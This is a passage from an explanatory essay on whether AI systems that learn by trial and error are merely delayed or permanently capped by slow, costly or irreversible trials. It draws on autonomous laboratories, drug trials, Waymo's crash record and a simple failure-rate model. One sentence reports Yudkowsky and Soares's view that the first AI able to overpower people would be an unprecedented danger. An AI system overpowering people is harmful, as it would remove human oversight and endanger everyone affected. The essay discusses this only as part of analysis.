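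Laboratories can also get more data from each trial. In 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a system that varies a chemical reaction continuously and measures it as it runs, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. The group reported that the system collected at least ten times as much data as earlier methods. This supports the reply to the pass-or-fail calculation, at least for experiments that an instrument can measure throughout.

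More trials help only if the laboratory interprets them correctly. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials*, reported that their robots made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the measurements in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought the automated analysis had mistaken many known, disordered compounds for the ordered ones the laboratory was trying to make.

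It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from trial and error. GPT-5 had a web browser and relevant papers, so it may have gained as much from other people's experiments as from its own. The protein result came from one protein, and the earlier researchers had a different number of trials. The robots that learned to assemble a motherboard within hours also had help from demonstrations and human corrections.

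In both fields, a failed trial usually meant a wasted sample or a dropped part. These results are evidence that learners can succeed when trials are costly and slow, but they provide little evidence about trials that are irreversible.

### How a delay can become a cap

Waymo's crash record is better evidence about irreversible errors. At least on city streets, that record is hard to reconcile with the idea that such errors cap learners at the human level. The two decades of development are consistent with the errors delaying learners. But a learner might never catch up in at least three circumstances.

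A learner can run out of money before running enough trials. Osteoporosis researchers have an unusually good animal model, and 84% of late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet Teslo reports that only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development, because the trials cost so much. A better drug is biologically possible, but patients will not get one unless someone pays for the trials.

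The world can also change faster than the learner gathers evidence. Suppose a learner needs n trials to master a task and can run r trials a year, and that what it learns stays true for L years. It can catch up only if

n / r < L

At 1,000 trials a year, a question that requires 16,000 trials takes 16 years to answer. If conditions change completely every ten years, the learner will never have an up-to-date answer. Traders face this problem when imitators remove an advantage before anyone can confirm that it exists. A learner that needs fewer trials can answer in time, so this limit depends on the learning method as well as on the environment.

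The third circumstance is a danger that comes without a milder warning. A learner with relevant prior knowledge would avoid the dilemma in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem. But someone has to supply that knowledge, and if nobody has met the danger before, they can draw only on theory or similar cases. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the first AI system able to overpower people will be such a danger.

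### Measurements that could tell them apart

Researchers could plot how often a learner fails against the number of real trials it has had. In a simple model, the failure rate after n trials is

f(n) = c + a × n^(−b)

where a and b describe how quickly the learner improves and c is the failure rate that no further practice removes. If c is zero, the learner faces only a delay. With a = 1 and b = ½, the two possibilities look like this:

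| Real trials | Failure rate with c = 0 | Failure rate with c = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The curves are almost identical early in training. After 100 trials, a tester would need nearly 14,000 test runs to estimate the failure rate to within half a percentage point. After a million trials, 1,000 test runs would produce about one failure under one curve and six under the other, which is often enough to tell them apart. Claims that a cap does or doesn't exist therefore deserve little confidence if they are based on the first few years of a technology. Testers would also have to record severe failures separately, because a learner may keep reducing minor errors while its rate of fatal ones stays the same.

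Agents with the same average success rate can also differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. One always fails at the same 10%, so its owner can give those tasks to somebody else. The other fails at random, so its owner never knows which results to trust. Researchers including Kapoor and Narayanan have proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard (2026). If accuracy kept rising across generations of agents while reliability stayed flat, more capable models alone would not be making agents more reliable.

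Developers could test Cotra's idea by counting how many real trials each new generation of models needs to learn an unfamiliar job. A fall from 10 million to 10,000 would mean that practice in games and simulators was replacing real experience. If the number levelled off above what people are willing to permit, that would be evidence of a practical limit on what trial-and-error learners can achieve. Developers would also have to disclose what each model had already trained on, because otherwise nobody could tell fast learning from prior knowledge.

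Narayanan has said he would be most convinced that his view was wrong if work done purely or mostly in a laboratory produced a real-world skill, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also accept convincing simulations, or strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, as evidence against his view. Driverless cars don't meet the laboratory condition, because their developers relied on years of driving on public roads.

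Comparing drug development across countries could test how much trial speed matters without putting an AI system in charge. Australia lets most early drug trials begin after an ethics committee approves them, without a separate scientific review by the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that sites there can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as sites in the United States. If researchers with similar AI tools developed better drugs sooner where trials started faster, slow trials would be one of the things limiting progress. If the drugs improved no faster, the limit would be something else, perhaps how little researchers can learn from an early trial about a disease that takes decades to develop.
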